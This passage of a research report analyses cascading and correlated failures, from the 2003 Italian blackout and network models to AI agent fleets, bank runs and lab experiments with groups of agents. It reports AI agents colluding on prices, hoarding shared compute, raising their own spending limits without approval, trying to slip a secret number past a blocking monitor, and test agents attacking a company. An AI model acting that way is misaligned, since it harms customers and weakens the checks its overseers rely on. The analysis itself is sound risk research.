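### The Italian blackout of September 2003

Buldyrev and colleagues present the blackout that hit most of Italy on 28 September 2003 as a real example of such a cascade. They write that power station shutdowns led to failures in an internet network, which caused more power stations to break down. They use a map linking each internet server to the nearest power station to show how the loss of one station could break up both networks.

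The official investigation describes a different sequence. According to UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), published by the association of continental Europe's grid operators, Italy was importing about a quarter of its electricity when a Swiss power line touched a tree at 03:01. The line's load shifted to a second Swiss line, which could carry the excess for only about 15 minutes. At 03:25 that line also touched a tree, and the remaining lines into Italy disconnected within about 12 seconds. The Italian grid collapsed two and a half minutes later. UCTE gives four main reasons for the collapse, none of which is a communications network failure. Berizzi (2004), in *The Italian 2003 blackout*, also attributes the collapse to the sudden loss of imports and to automatic equipment that did not disconnect enough demand to compensate.

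Buldyrev and colleagues cite Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues (2008), *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models*, for their account of the blackout. Rosato and colleagues say that communication failures interfered with the system that controls the grid, but they place this interference during the restoration of power. Their simulation follows failures from the grid to GARR, the internet backbone for Italian public research, whereas Buldyrev and colleagues describe the internet network in their example as a control system.

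The Italian case is therefore weak evidence that failures passing between two networks can cause a collapse, but better evidence that they can prolong one. Power returned to nearly all of northern Italy by 08:00, but not to Sicily until 21:40. Any estimate of harm has to include that delay, since a day-long blackout does much more damage than an hour-long one.

### Links that absorb load

In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, connections between networks can only spread failure, but real connections also let one network support another, as when a power grid imports electricity. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) includes this benefit by using the sandpile model, a standard way to represent cascading overloads.

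In the sandpile model, grains of sand represent load and land on nodes at random. When a node holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain along each link, which may cause its neighbours to topple. Brummitt and colleagues built two networks of 2,000 nodes, in which each node had three links within its own network, and gave a share of the nodes an extra link to the other network.

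In the sandpile model, adding a few links between two networks made large cascades less likely. As the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of a given network fell by about 70%. Most cascades are small, so the neighbouring network usually absorbed the load it received. Beyond 7.5%, large cascades became more common again, because the extra links let overloads in the neighbouring network spread back and because each new link increased the amount of sand the system could hold, and so the amount that could fall.

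Even at the level of linking that was best for each network, the largest cascades across the two together were slightly bigger than before. A grid operator that looked only at its own record would see an improvement while the worst case for the whole system got worse. Operators may also disagree about how many links to build. When Brummitt and colleagues gave one network four links per node and the other three, the network with four did best with extra links at about 30% of its nodes, and the network with three at about 5%.

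An overloaded node in the sandpile model affects its neighbours, but power from a failed line shifts to parallel lines that may be hundreds of miles away. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, therefore simulated power flows on a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid and coupled it to a communication network. This network let a control centre detect overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before the lines failed.

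Korkali and colleagues tested three versions of a model of linked power and communication networks. In the first, communication nodes had reliable batteries and kept working during a power cut. In the second, a node was more likely to fail the more power its area lost. In both, adding links between the networks made the grid more robust, and linking every node was best. In the third, a failed communication node immediately shut down the power station or customers attached to it, and every added link made the grid less robust. They consider this version unrealistic because engineers design grids to avoid such dependence.

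The third version comes closest to Buldyrev and colleagues' assumption that when one partner fails, so does the other, so their prediction of an abrupt collapse may apply only to badly designed systems. Korkali and colleagues found that the best level of coupling was always none or full, not the intermediate level that Brummitt and colleagues found. These results also come from simulations, and the simulated control centre always makes the best available decision, which makes it more reliable than the Swiss one was in 2003.

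A good empirical test would compare real outages in places with more and less closely coupled networks. Some recent work improves the simulations instead. For example, *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) models equipment that can run at reduced capacity as well as fail, and warns that a map of connections alone can be misleading.

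### Agents as links between sectors

Sectors depended on one another long before AI agents. The Italian blackout disrupted railways, hospitals and banks, all of which need electricity. But this dependence runs mostly in one direction, since a hospital that closes does not shut down a power station. A single agent service that handled payments, deliveries, hospital supplies and electricity trading could spread failures from any of these sectors to the others. If agents also helped to run the grid, they and the grid would depend on each other, as the power stations and computers do in Buldyrev and colleagues' model.

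Suppose that payments and logistics each have a branching factor of 0.8, so a failure in either sector leads on average to five failures in total, all in that sector. Now suppose that both sectors start to use one agent service, and that each failure also causes *c* failures in the other sector on average. If a cascade starts in payments, the mean number of failures there, *a*, and in logistics, *b*, satisfy

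*a* = 1 + 0.8*a* + *cb* and *b* = 0.8*b* + *ca*.

| Failures caused in the other sector, *c* | Mean failures where the cascade starts | Mean failures in the other sector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 20 |
| 0.19 | 51.3 | 48.7 | 100 |

When *c* reaches 0.2, the total is limited only by the size of the two sectors. An analyst who studied each sector separately would still find that each payments failure causes 0.8 others in payments, and would see no reason to raise the bound for either sector. When more sectors share the service, weaker links have the same effect. With four sectors, each linked to the other three, *c* only has to reach about 0.067.

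The shared service could also make cascades smaller. If it detected faults early and cut the branching factor within each sector from 0.8 to 0.6, the mean total would be four failures even with a *c* of 0.15, fewer than the original five. This is a simple example of Korkali and colleagues' result. Whether cascades shrink depends on whether agents stop more failures inside sectors than they carry between them.

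Bounds for separate sectors can fail even without a long cascade. A hospital can get through a payments outage by buying on credit, and through a delivery failure by paying another supplier for an urgent order. If payments and deliveries fail at once, it may be able to do neither. The worst past loss in each sector usually occurred while the other sectors were working, so even the sum of those losses may be too low a bound for a joint failure. A common shock, such as a flaw in an AI model that several sectors use, could cause a joint failure directly.

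### Repair, substitution and rerouting

Nodes in Buldyrev and colleagues' model never recover. In Italy, engineers needed up to 18 hours to reconnect the last customers, so repair shortened the blackout but came too late to limit its extent. Operators might restart a failed agent in seconds, fast enough to limit how far the failure spreads. But repair can depend on the networks that failed. UCTE thought Italy could have recovered faster if more power stations had kept themselves running or restarted without outside electricity. Similarly, an agent service that needs a payments system to buy computing capacity could have trouble restarting if that system failed.

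The model also gives each node one irreplaceable partner. A shop that can take cash when its payment agent fails needs only its connection to suppliers, like a node in a single network. If enough shops can do this, a pair of networks can shrink gradually instead of collapsing. But these substitutes cost money to maintain and require staff to stay in practice, so fewer nodes may have one after the shared service has worked well for years.

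People can also reroute power, goods and money around a failure. In 2003, ten minutes after the first line failed, Swiss operators phoned Italian operators and asked them to cut imports by 300 megawatts. Italy was using about 3,500 megawatts to pump water uphill for storage, and UCTE considers that switching off those pumps was the appropriate response. The operators did not know that the second line could carry its load for only 15 minutes. None of the models includes people who ask for less than a tenth of the right remedy when all of it is available, so leaving people out does not always make a model too pessimistic.

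These models measure the number of failed nodes rather than harm. The Italian grid collapsed completely by that measure, yet the blackout was over within a day. A joint failure of payments, deliveries and hospital supplies that lasted for weeks could do far more damage with fewer failed nodes, so a bound on harm would also need a limit on recovery time.

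## Models of fast agents that share one AI model

AI agents that run on the same model may not fail at random, unlike the nodes that Buldyrev and colleagues remove to start their cascades. The agents may all make the same mistake at once, and the damage may spread before anyone can respond. Economists have begun to model both possibilities, mostly for finance. Their results suggest that a bound taken from past crises could be too low, but these results depend on assumptions that nobody has yet checked against data.

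### Why more agents do not average out a shared fault

Suppose that *N* agents each fail with probability *p* in a given period, and that the correlation between any two agents' failures is *c*. If *c* is 0, the agents fail independently, and if *c* is 1, they always fail together. The expected share of agents that fail is *p* in either case. What changes is the variance, which measures how far the actual share tends to stray from *p*. Each agent contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of *c* × *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the sum by *N*² gives the variance of the failed share:

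[*N* × *p*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1) × *c* × *p*(1 − *p*)] / *N*² = *p*(1 − *p*)[*c* + (1 − *c*)/*N*].

As *N* grows, (1 − *c*)/*N* shrinks towards zero, but *c* stays the same. The table gives the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, for agents that each fail 1% of the time.

| Number of agents | Standard deviation if *c* = 0 | Standard deviation if *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
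| 1 | 9.95% | 9.95% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 4.54% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 4.45% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 4.45% |

A large population of independent agents loses almost exactly 1% every period. When the correlation is 0.2, increasing the population from ten thousand agents to a million makes no visible difference.

An insurer can use many customers' premiums to pay for a few losses only if the customers do not all claim at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn of correlated losses because three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. They advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that arise from the failure of a model provider. Businesses would then bear these losses themselves, although they are the hardest to spread.

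The variance doesn't determine the worst case, however. Consider two large hypothetical populations of agents that both have a *p* of 0.01 and a *c* of 0.2. In the first, agents fail independently in four periods out of five. In the fifth, they all depend on one component that has a 1% chance of breaking, so every agent fails at once in about one period in 500. In the second population, an unusual input arrives in about one period in 21 and defeats 21% of the agents, and nothing goes wrong the rest of the time. The worst loss in the first is nearly five times the worst loss in the second, but an analyst who had measured *p* and *c* perfectly could not tell the two apart. Laboratory experiments can estimate how often AI models make the same errors, but bounding harm also requires knowing how many agents fail in the worst period.

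### A loss floor and a contagion threshold

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary August 2026 paper by Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve, applies this reasoning to groups of agents that share a model. It draws on the method regulators use for bank loans, in which a common factor, such as a recession, causes many borrowers to default together. For agents, the common factor is the shared model.

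Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst periods. For the worst one period in 1,000, it is about 1% of agents if they fail independently, 21% in the imaginary population with the unusual input, and 100% in the one with the shared component. They prove that, for a fleet with a common exposure of this kind, expected shortfall has a floor, a minimum share of the fleet that remains however large the fleet grows. If a business doubles its number of agents without giving each one less to do, the harm at the floor therefore doubles too.

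They also find a threshold for contagion between agents, much like a branching factor of 1. Operators can keep a fleet below this threshold by dividing the fleet into segments, or by using models different enough that an exploit against one fails against another. But agents also read one another's messages, so a compromised agent can persuade others to do something harmful without exploiting any technical flaw. Suppose each compromised agent compromises 0.7 others through technical links and 0.5 through persuasion. The branching factor is then 1.2, and cutting the technical links lowers it to 0.5. If persuasion alone gave 1.1, an outbreak could still grow after operators cut every technical link.

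Agents that defer to one another can raise the floor. If a fault directly causes a share *f* of agents to fail, and deference to failed agents adds λ times the total failed share, the total is *f* / (1 − λ), the same as for a cascade with a branching factor of λ. If λ is 0.5, every loss doubles, including the floor. If agents defer to one another more under stress, λ rises when losses are already high. Nagaraj and Lee show that this can make agents fail together even if they run on different models.

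These results are theorems. The paper's simulations mostly check the algebra, and all its numbers are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee say the main open problem is estimating the real quantities from records of deployed agents. Their lower bound also does not imply an upper bound. Banks had common exposures long before AI, including to the American housing market in 2008, so the record of past crises already reflects some correlation. Under the theorems, past losses are a poor guide only if shared models raise the correlation above its past level, and nobody has shown how much they raise it.

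### What monitoring can and cannot prevent

The paper's most striking conclusion is that no amount of monitoring can lower the risk of an irreversible disaster. The reasoning starts with an assumption that irreversible actions occur at a rate *h* that monitoring does not affect. The chance of at least one within *t* years is then

1 − *e*^(−*ht*).

If *h* is 1% a year, the chance over ten years is 9.5%. Better surveillance would not change this figure, because the formula does not depend on how well anyone watches the agents. Only a smaller *h* would lower it, for example if operators removed an agent's ability to perform the dangerous action.

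The conclusion therefore follows almost directly from the assumption. The assumption is reasonable for an action that takes effect immediately, such as releasing a chemical or publishing a secret. It is less reasonable for a bank transfer, because a bank can hold large payments for an hour while someone checks them. If those checks stopped 90% of harmful payments, *h* would fall to 0.1% and the ten-year chance to about 1%. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since an enforced delay could count as prevention instead of monitoring. In practice, a safeguard has to act before the harmful step, not just raise an alarm afterwards.

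### How far a cascade grows before anyone responds

If the number of failures doubles every *d* minutes and people take *D* minutes to respond, the number grows by a factor of

2^(*D*/*d*)

before they do anything. With an hour's delay, a cascade that doubles every day grows by 3%. One that doubles every five minutes has time for twelve doublings and grows 4,096-fold.

| Doubling time | Growth during an hour's delay | Time until failures have grown tenfold |
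|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 3.3 days |
| 1 hour | 2-fold | 3.3 hours |
| 5 minutes | 4,096-fold | 17 minutes |
| 1 minute | Limited only by the size of the system | 3.3 minutes |

Taking ten minutes longer to decide makes little difference to the damage in the first row but quadruples it in the third. For this reason, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that supervision after the event stops being an effective way to manage risk when AI acts on its own.

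The formula does not apply to a common shock, which involves no doubling. A fast response to such a shock shortens the failure but does not limit how many agents it reaches.

### Bank runs that take days, hours or minutes

Bank runs have already become much faster. In September 2008, customers of the US bank Washington Mutual withdrew about $16.7 billion, roughly 9% of its deposits, in the ten days before regulators closed it. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew about $42 billion, around a quarter of its deposits, in one day, and tried to withdraw some $100 billion more the next day. The share of deposits withdrawn per day was more than 25 times as high in the second run.

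BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?*, an article from a German cryptocurrency site, attributes much of the speed in 2023 to banking by phone and to social media. The customers were also unusually alike. Many were technology companies that knew one another and shared investors, and more than 90% of the bank's deposits were uninsured. It's hard to say how much of the difference between the two runs came from phones and how much from similar customers with uninsured deposits.

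The faster run did not lead to a larger crisis. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday, and by Sunday evening the government had promised to protect all of its deposits. A defender of the upper bound can point out that rescuers kept up with much faster withdrawals. However, the rescuers had a weekend to work, and customers who use agents to withdraw money may do so over the weekend.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026 that AI agents could speed up bank runs, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). Until now, he said, a customer has had to order each transfer, but an AI agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money at once. If many customers used similar agents, runs could unfold within minutes, too fast for banks to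 find cash or for regulators to intervene.

Deposit insurance removes the fear behind a bank run but not the wish for a better rate, so it would protect banks less if agents moved deposits to earn more interest. Someone with $10,000 in a savings account could earn an extra $100 a year at a bank that pays one percentage point more. Many people don't bother to switch, and banks depend on that. An agent could switch in seconds, so a bank might lose much of its funding without any customers panicking. Most of the money would move to other banks, which could lend it back, but they would have to decide to do so quickly.

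This has not happened. Crosman (2026), *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, written for American Banker a few weeks before the speech, cites technical hurdles and customers' inertia as reasons not to expect agents to sweep deposits out of banks soon. Barr gave no figures for such transfers, but he did report that large banks have found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without any way for the bank to verify that the customer agreed. A Reuters report carried by CNA adds that 87% of the contacts in a recent Federal Reserve survey named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. The worries it lists are cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI companies and a fall in share prices, so the figure is poor evidence of concern about agents and deposits.

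### How fast investors change the odds for everyone

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model why faster investors could make a crisis more likely. Each investor chooses to stay or run. The strength of the system, θ, is the share of investors who must run to bring it down. Staying costs *k* and pays *g* if the system survives, while a successful run costs and pays nothing.

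In the model, an investor who is exactly undecided between running and staying considers it equally likely that any share of the others, from 0 to 100%, will run. The chance that fewer than θ of them run is therefore θ, so staying is worth *gθ* − *k* on average, which is zero when θ = *k*/*g*. The system collapses if θ is below this value, because running is then the better choice, and survives if θ is above it.

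Now suppose that people who try to run get out in time with probability *s*, while AI agents always do. If agents make up a share *m* of investors, the threshold becomes

θ* = (*k*/*g*) × [(1 − *m*)*s* + *m*].

With *k* = 1, *g* = 2 and *s* = 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 when no investors are agents, 0.40 when half are, and 0.50 when all are. A system that would fail only if at least 35% of investors ran is therefore safe when all investors are people but collapses once half are agents, even though its finances haven't changed.

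Under the same formula, agents can raise the threshold by at most a factor of 1/*s*. If phones have already raised *s* to 0.9, replacing every person with an agent would raise the threshold only from 0.45 to 0.50. The run on Silicon Valley Bank suggests that *s* may already be high, at least for some customers.

The model's other mechanisms concern information. If agents read the same evidence accurately, they all stay when the system is above the threshold and all run when it is below, so there are fewer false alarms and more complete runs. If they also rely on the same public signals, either outcome can become self-fulfilling, and a small piece of false news could determine which one occurs.

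Danielsson and Uthemann conclude from this that AI will probably reduce everyday market swings but make rare, extreme ones worse. If they are right, the record would look reassuring just as the danger grew, because agents would absorb the small shocks that usually serve as warnings of larger ones. They add that firms trust AI with bigger decisions after it succeeds at routine ones, although it has little to learn from in an unprecedented crisis.

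The formula describes how likely a crisis is, not how much damage it does. The claim that crises will be more severe rests on a separate argument, that everyone selling quickly at once will push prices down further. The model also omits central bank intervention, which ended the run of 2023.

### Fixing, mixing and halting agents

A single update can correct every agent that runs on a shared model, but it has to arrive within a few doubling times to contain a spreading fault. If failures double every five minutes and engineers need half an hour to find and correct the fault, failures will have grown 64-fold, and the update will not recover money that agents have already sent. A bad update can also make many systems fail at once, as has happened in some real outages.

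Spreading agents across providers reduces the correlation between their failures. If a third of agents run on each of three models, and failures have a correlation of 0.2 within a model and none between models, the floor of 4.45% in the earlier table falls to 2.57%. If each model has a shared component that breaks in one period in 500, all three break together once in 125 million periods, but at least one breaks about once in 167. Businesses would face more frequent failures, but each would affect a third as many agents.

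These figures assume that the models are independent. If the correlation between models is 0.1, the floor is 3.63%, which undoes most of the reduction. Models used in finance are likely to overlap in this way. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports Barr's concern about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, and Danielsson and Uthemann point out that many institutions buy the same data from Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P Global. A firm also has little reason to pick a worse model for variety, since most of the benefit goes to others. Nagaraj and Lee find the same problem in their model, where firms left to themselves spend too little on prevention.

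Danielsson and Uthemann accept that automatic trading halts have contained the swings caused by high-frequency traders, whose programs usually handle one security or a few closely related ones. They doubt that halts will work as well against agents that can anticipate a halt and move to another market.

Barr asked for technical limits on what agents can do. If a bank limited agents' total withdrawals to 2% of its deposits an hour, it would take twelve and a half hours to lose 25%, long enough for a central bank to arrange a loan. The bank would have to enforce the limit itself. According to BTC-ECHO, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on digital wallets without a person's approval. Even if agents cannot change the limit, those that expect it to restrict withdrawals have a reason to withdraw early.

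To remove that reason, Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks commit in advance to lend or buy automatically once prices fall by a set amount. Agents would then gain nothing from a strategy that pays off only if prices fall further, so they would not adopt it. The promise might encourage firms to take more risk beforehand. The proposal also depends on an institution that can create as much money as a run requires. No institution can create hospital staff or delivery vans that way, so the remedy would do much less for a failure outside finance.

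## Laboratory experiments with groups of AI agents

The investors and fleets in these models are equations, and economists chose how similar to make them. Other researchers have put language models into small simulated markets, committees and fisheries and recorded what they do. Their results are evidence about how often agents make the same mistake and whether a failing group can recover without outside help.

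### Markets and shared resources

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report the widest range of tests in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. They built 15 scenarios with two to eleven agents each and ran most of them only a few times. They name the models for only some scenarios. Those models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are all well behind the leading models of late 2026.

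In one scenario, three agents sell identical goods that cost 10 each to supply. For ten rounds, each seller posts a price and can message the others, and the lowest price wins the sale. Competition should push the price down towards 10. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices drifted upwards or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions also recommended valuing long-term returns, and in three of five when they added a patient, reward-seeking personality. The runs show that language models can drift into high prices without instructions to collude. They are weak evidence that personality matters. If it had no effect, the three collusive runs in the last two groups would still all fall in one group by chance one time in six.

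In another scenario, five agents share a server that can supply 20 units of computing power per round. Each requests between 2 and 8 units. If the total request *X* exceeds 20, each agent receives only its request multiplied by (20/*X*)². If everyone asks for 4, everyone gets 4. An agent that asks for 8 while the others ask for 4 gets about 5.6, and the others get 2.8. If all five ask for 8, each gets 2, and an agent that cuts its own request to 4 gets only 1.2. Each agent therefore has an incentive to ask for more and no incentive to be the first to cut back. The agents received a report on the lost capacity after every round, but some kept refusing to reduce their requests. Instructing agents to put the shared limit ahead of their own tasks reduced the waste but did not eliminate it.

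*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulation, built by Microsoft researchers, in which customers' agents search for, question and pay agents for restaurants and contractors. Leading models came close to the best possible outcome only under ideal search conditions, and their performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better one. Since all the models had this bias, using a mixture of them would not remove it. Businesses in such a market would have a reason to speed up their agents instead of improving their offers.

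### Committees that adopt the wrong answer

Huang and colleagues also tested whether groups of agents correct a member's error or spread it. In one scenario, ten agents discussed a false news story for five rounds, and an eleventh combined their opinions into a verdict. Seven of the ten relied on popular sources and three on specialist ones. The verdict was wrong in six of ten runs, which Huang and colleagues attribute to conformity with the majority. Their counts suggest a different explanation, because in four of those six runs more agents had called the story false than true, and the eleventh agent overruled them.

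A second committee experiment gives better evidence of conformity. Ten agents debated how to fix a faulty phone, and a moderator chose between a software patch, which was the correct fix, and a slower processor. Agents playing engineers had evidence for the patch, while agents playing analysts had customer reviews that favored the slower processor.

| Larger camp | Moderator's initial view | Runs that ended with the wrong remedy |
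|---|---|---|
| Seven analysts | Wrong | 2 of 4 |
| Seven analysts | Right | 4 of 4 |
| Seven engineers | Wrong | 1 of 4 |
| Seven engineers | Right | 0 of 4 |

The committee chose wrongly in six of eight runs when most members were mistaken, and in one of eight when most were right. Discussion misled a correct moderator as well as correcting a mistaken one. Whether such a group reduces errors depends on how many members start with the same mistake.

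In a medical scenario, five agents worked in sequence on a treatment plan. The second recommended the correct plan, and the third, playing a senior doctor, recommended a wrong one. The final plan was correct in all ten runs when the later agents were told nothing about the doctor's standing. It was wrong in all ten when their instructions described the doctor as highly experienced, even though the instructions also warned that authorities can make mistakes.

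### Conventions and tipping points

Larger groups can settle on a shared behaviour without a leader. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random from groups of 24 and had each choose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent could see its last five encounters, but its instructions did not mention a wider group. All agents in a group ran on the same model, either one of three versions of Meta's Llama or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every group converged on a single letter, most within about 15 rounds, and so did groups of up to 200.

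Groups also developed preferences that their members lacked. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M over Q 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. By their third encounter they chose M about 56% of the time, because they responded differently to the same history when the letters were swapped. Later encounters reinforced the imbalance, and M became the usual convention, which could not have been predicted from an agent's first choices.

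Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always gave the rival letter, to see how many were needed to overturn a settled convention. Experiments with people suggest that about 25% of a group is enough. The share of AI agents needed ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any dissenters. A tipping point measured in human groups is therefore a poor guide to how many faulty agents could change the behavior of an AI population.

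Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the game favours agreement because players narrow their vocabulary to the last word that matched. As their title suggests, models may also have learned the expected result from published work in their training text. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the narrowing rule as a standard part of the game and points to the group preferences and tipping points as the more important findings. The objection weakens the finding that groups reach agreement, but it explains the tipping points less well, since models that merely repeated the literature should have produced thresholds within the published theoretical range of 10 to 40%.

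### How often different models make the same mistake

Businesses might avoid some of these problems by using agents from several providers, if the models fail in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answer, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

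Kim and colleagues' 60% is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong. Suppose two models each fail at 10% of tasks. If their failures are independent, both fail at 1% of tasks and give the same wrong answer at 0.6%. If they struggle with the same hard tasks and both fail at 8%, they give the same wrong answer at 4.8%. The 60% is consistent with either case, so it can't serve as the correlation *c* in the formula for a fleet's losses.

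Other tests suggest that failures do coincide. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If each model had independently failed on 80% of the questions, all 37 would have missed only about three of the same questions. The official answer key may have been wrong for some of the 160.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reports the same pattern. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. By comparison, if 15 models each answered 80% of questions correctly and failed independently, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

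Shared errors also make it harder for one agent to check another. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. They then simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Part of that gap is reasonable because some applicants were unsuitable for the job at any firm, but a suitable applicant whom the models misjudged would have few other places to apply.

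These tests are evidence against assuming that models from different providers fail independently. But they measure knowledge under exam conditions, and two purchasing agents with the same gap in their legal knowledge will not necessarily make a bad purchase on the same day.

### Whether a failing group recovers

Many researchers have studied recovery with a simulated fishery. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) gave groups of agents a shared resource that recovers only if they leave enough of it. All but the most powerful models failed to sustain it, and even the best survived in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents had to communicate to succeed. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes each group as five agents, each running its own copy of the same model.

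*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) repeated the fishery experiment in September 2026 with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven fish per round. After each round, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. With a capacity of 100, the agents can take the 35 fish they need each round indefinitely. If each takes 12 instead, the stock at the start of each round falls from 100 to 80 to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third round.

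Rehm let some groups write laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. In the harshest version, the capacity shrank to 56, which supported a catch of 28 fish, exactly enough for four agents. The table gives the share of 40 runs in which the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. Agents expelled by the others did not count as starved.

| Fish | Rules | Runs without starvation |
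|---|---|---|
| Plenty | No laws | 52.5% |
| Plenty | Laws by majority vote | 75.0% |
| Too few | No laws | 0% |
| Too few | Laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| Too few | Laws, with extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Too few | Laws that one agent can impose | 15.0% |
| Too few | Laws, with a reserve of 100 units | 27.5% |

Nearly half of the groups without laws failed even when there was plenty of fish. The apparent improvement from laws was large but not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.21). The newer models cannot be ranked against those of 2024, because the rules differ and Rehm reports the average of eight models rather than the best result. Stronger models than these eight were already available and might have done better.

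When fish were scarce, the agents recognised the problem but failed to act on it. Laws to expel a named member were the second most common kind of proposal, but only 1.6% of them passed. In a separate test, voters approved a law 8% of the time if the preview named the member it would remove, and 55% of the time if the same removal would happen later. Refusing to expel a colleague is not clearly a mistake, and many people would want agents to refuse. Sharing a reserve was a better solution, and ten of the 40 groups that had one kept all five members alive this way. This supports the argument that buffers and outside relief limit harm, and gives little reason to expect agents to rescue themselves without them.

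Huang and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising a problem and acting on it. When GPT-4o received an ambiguous request directly, it asked the user what they meant. When it worked as the first of several agents in a travel or trading service, it never asked, and in one case it picked one of the many towns called Springfield. In 12 runs of another trading scenario, three agents whose main goal was to protect the user's money received a bad initial instruction, such as never to sell, followed by news that contradicted it. One group changed course early, seven did so late and four never sold. The late corrections typically followed a market crash or trading halt, when the user had already lost money.

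Changing a group's design can help its agents agree. Three agents with conflicting cultural demands tried to plan a festival, and only one of three runs occasionally reached the score that counted as agreement. When the agent that summarised each round also proposed compromises, all three runs reached that score and stayed there. But that agent also awarded the scores, so in the second version it was grading the results of its own proposals.

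### What experiments of this size can establish

A few runs, like the runaway prices on Amazon, can prove that a mechanism exists but provide little evidence of how often it occurs. Huang and colleagues tested whether two agents could pass a secret number past a third that blocked any mention of numbers, and none of ten runs succeeded. Even if the true success rate were 26%, all ten runs would fail one time in 20. An upper bound depends mostly on rare disasters, which are even harder to detect. Forty runs would miss a one-in-1,000 outcome 96% of the time.

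The researchers' rules also limit the possible loss. Five agents can request at most 40 units from the shared server, so they can never waste more than half of its capacity. In the fishery, at most five agents can starve. Because these limits were written into the programs, they are no evidence that losses are limited outside the laboratory.

Simulations may also overstate harm, because no bank, regulator or engineer steps in to help. They may understate it because failures cannot spread to a power grid or a hospital, and runs of five to twelve rounds leave little time for slow damage to build up. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, acknowledges that the controls it discusses depend on filling gaps in the evidence about how groups of agents fail.

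Researchers could still narrow the uncertainty by repeating the same scenario with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. The group size beyond which adding agents no longer reduced the variation in failures between runs would give an estimate of the correlation, which Nagaraj and Lee's theorems do not specify. Ashery and colleagues' groups of 200 show that tests on this scale are possible, although their agents chose a letter, which is much simpler than running a business.

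## Observed failures of automated systems, 2010 to 2026

Researchers limit losses in their simulations, but real automated systems fail without that protection. Four cases since 2010 show how fast such failures can spread, how much the similarity between systems mattered, and what stopped them. The first three involved conventional programs. The fourth occurred in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company.

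### The Flash Crash of May 2010

American share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010, amid fears about Greek government debt, when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 in the afternoon. According to a joint report that the two American market regulators published that September, the company's selling program was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. The sale took about twenty minutes, whereas earlier that year the company had taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts.

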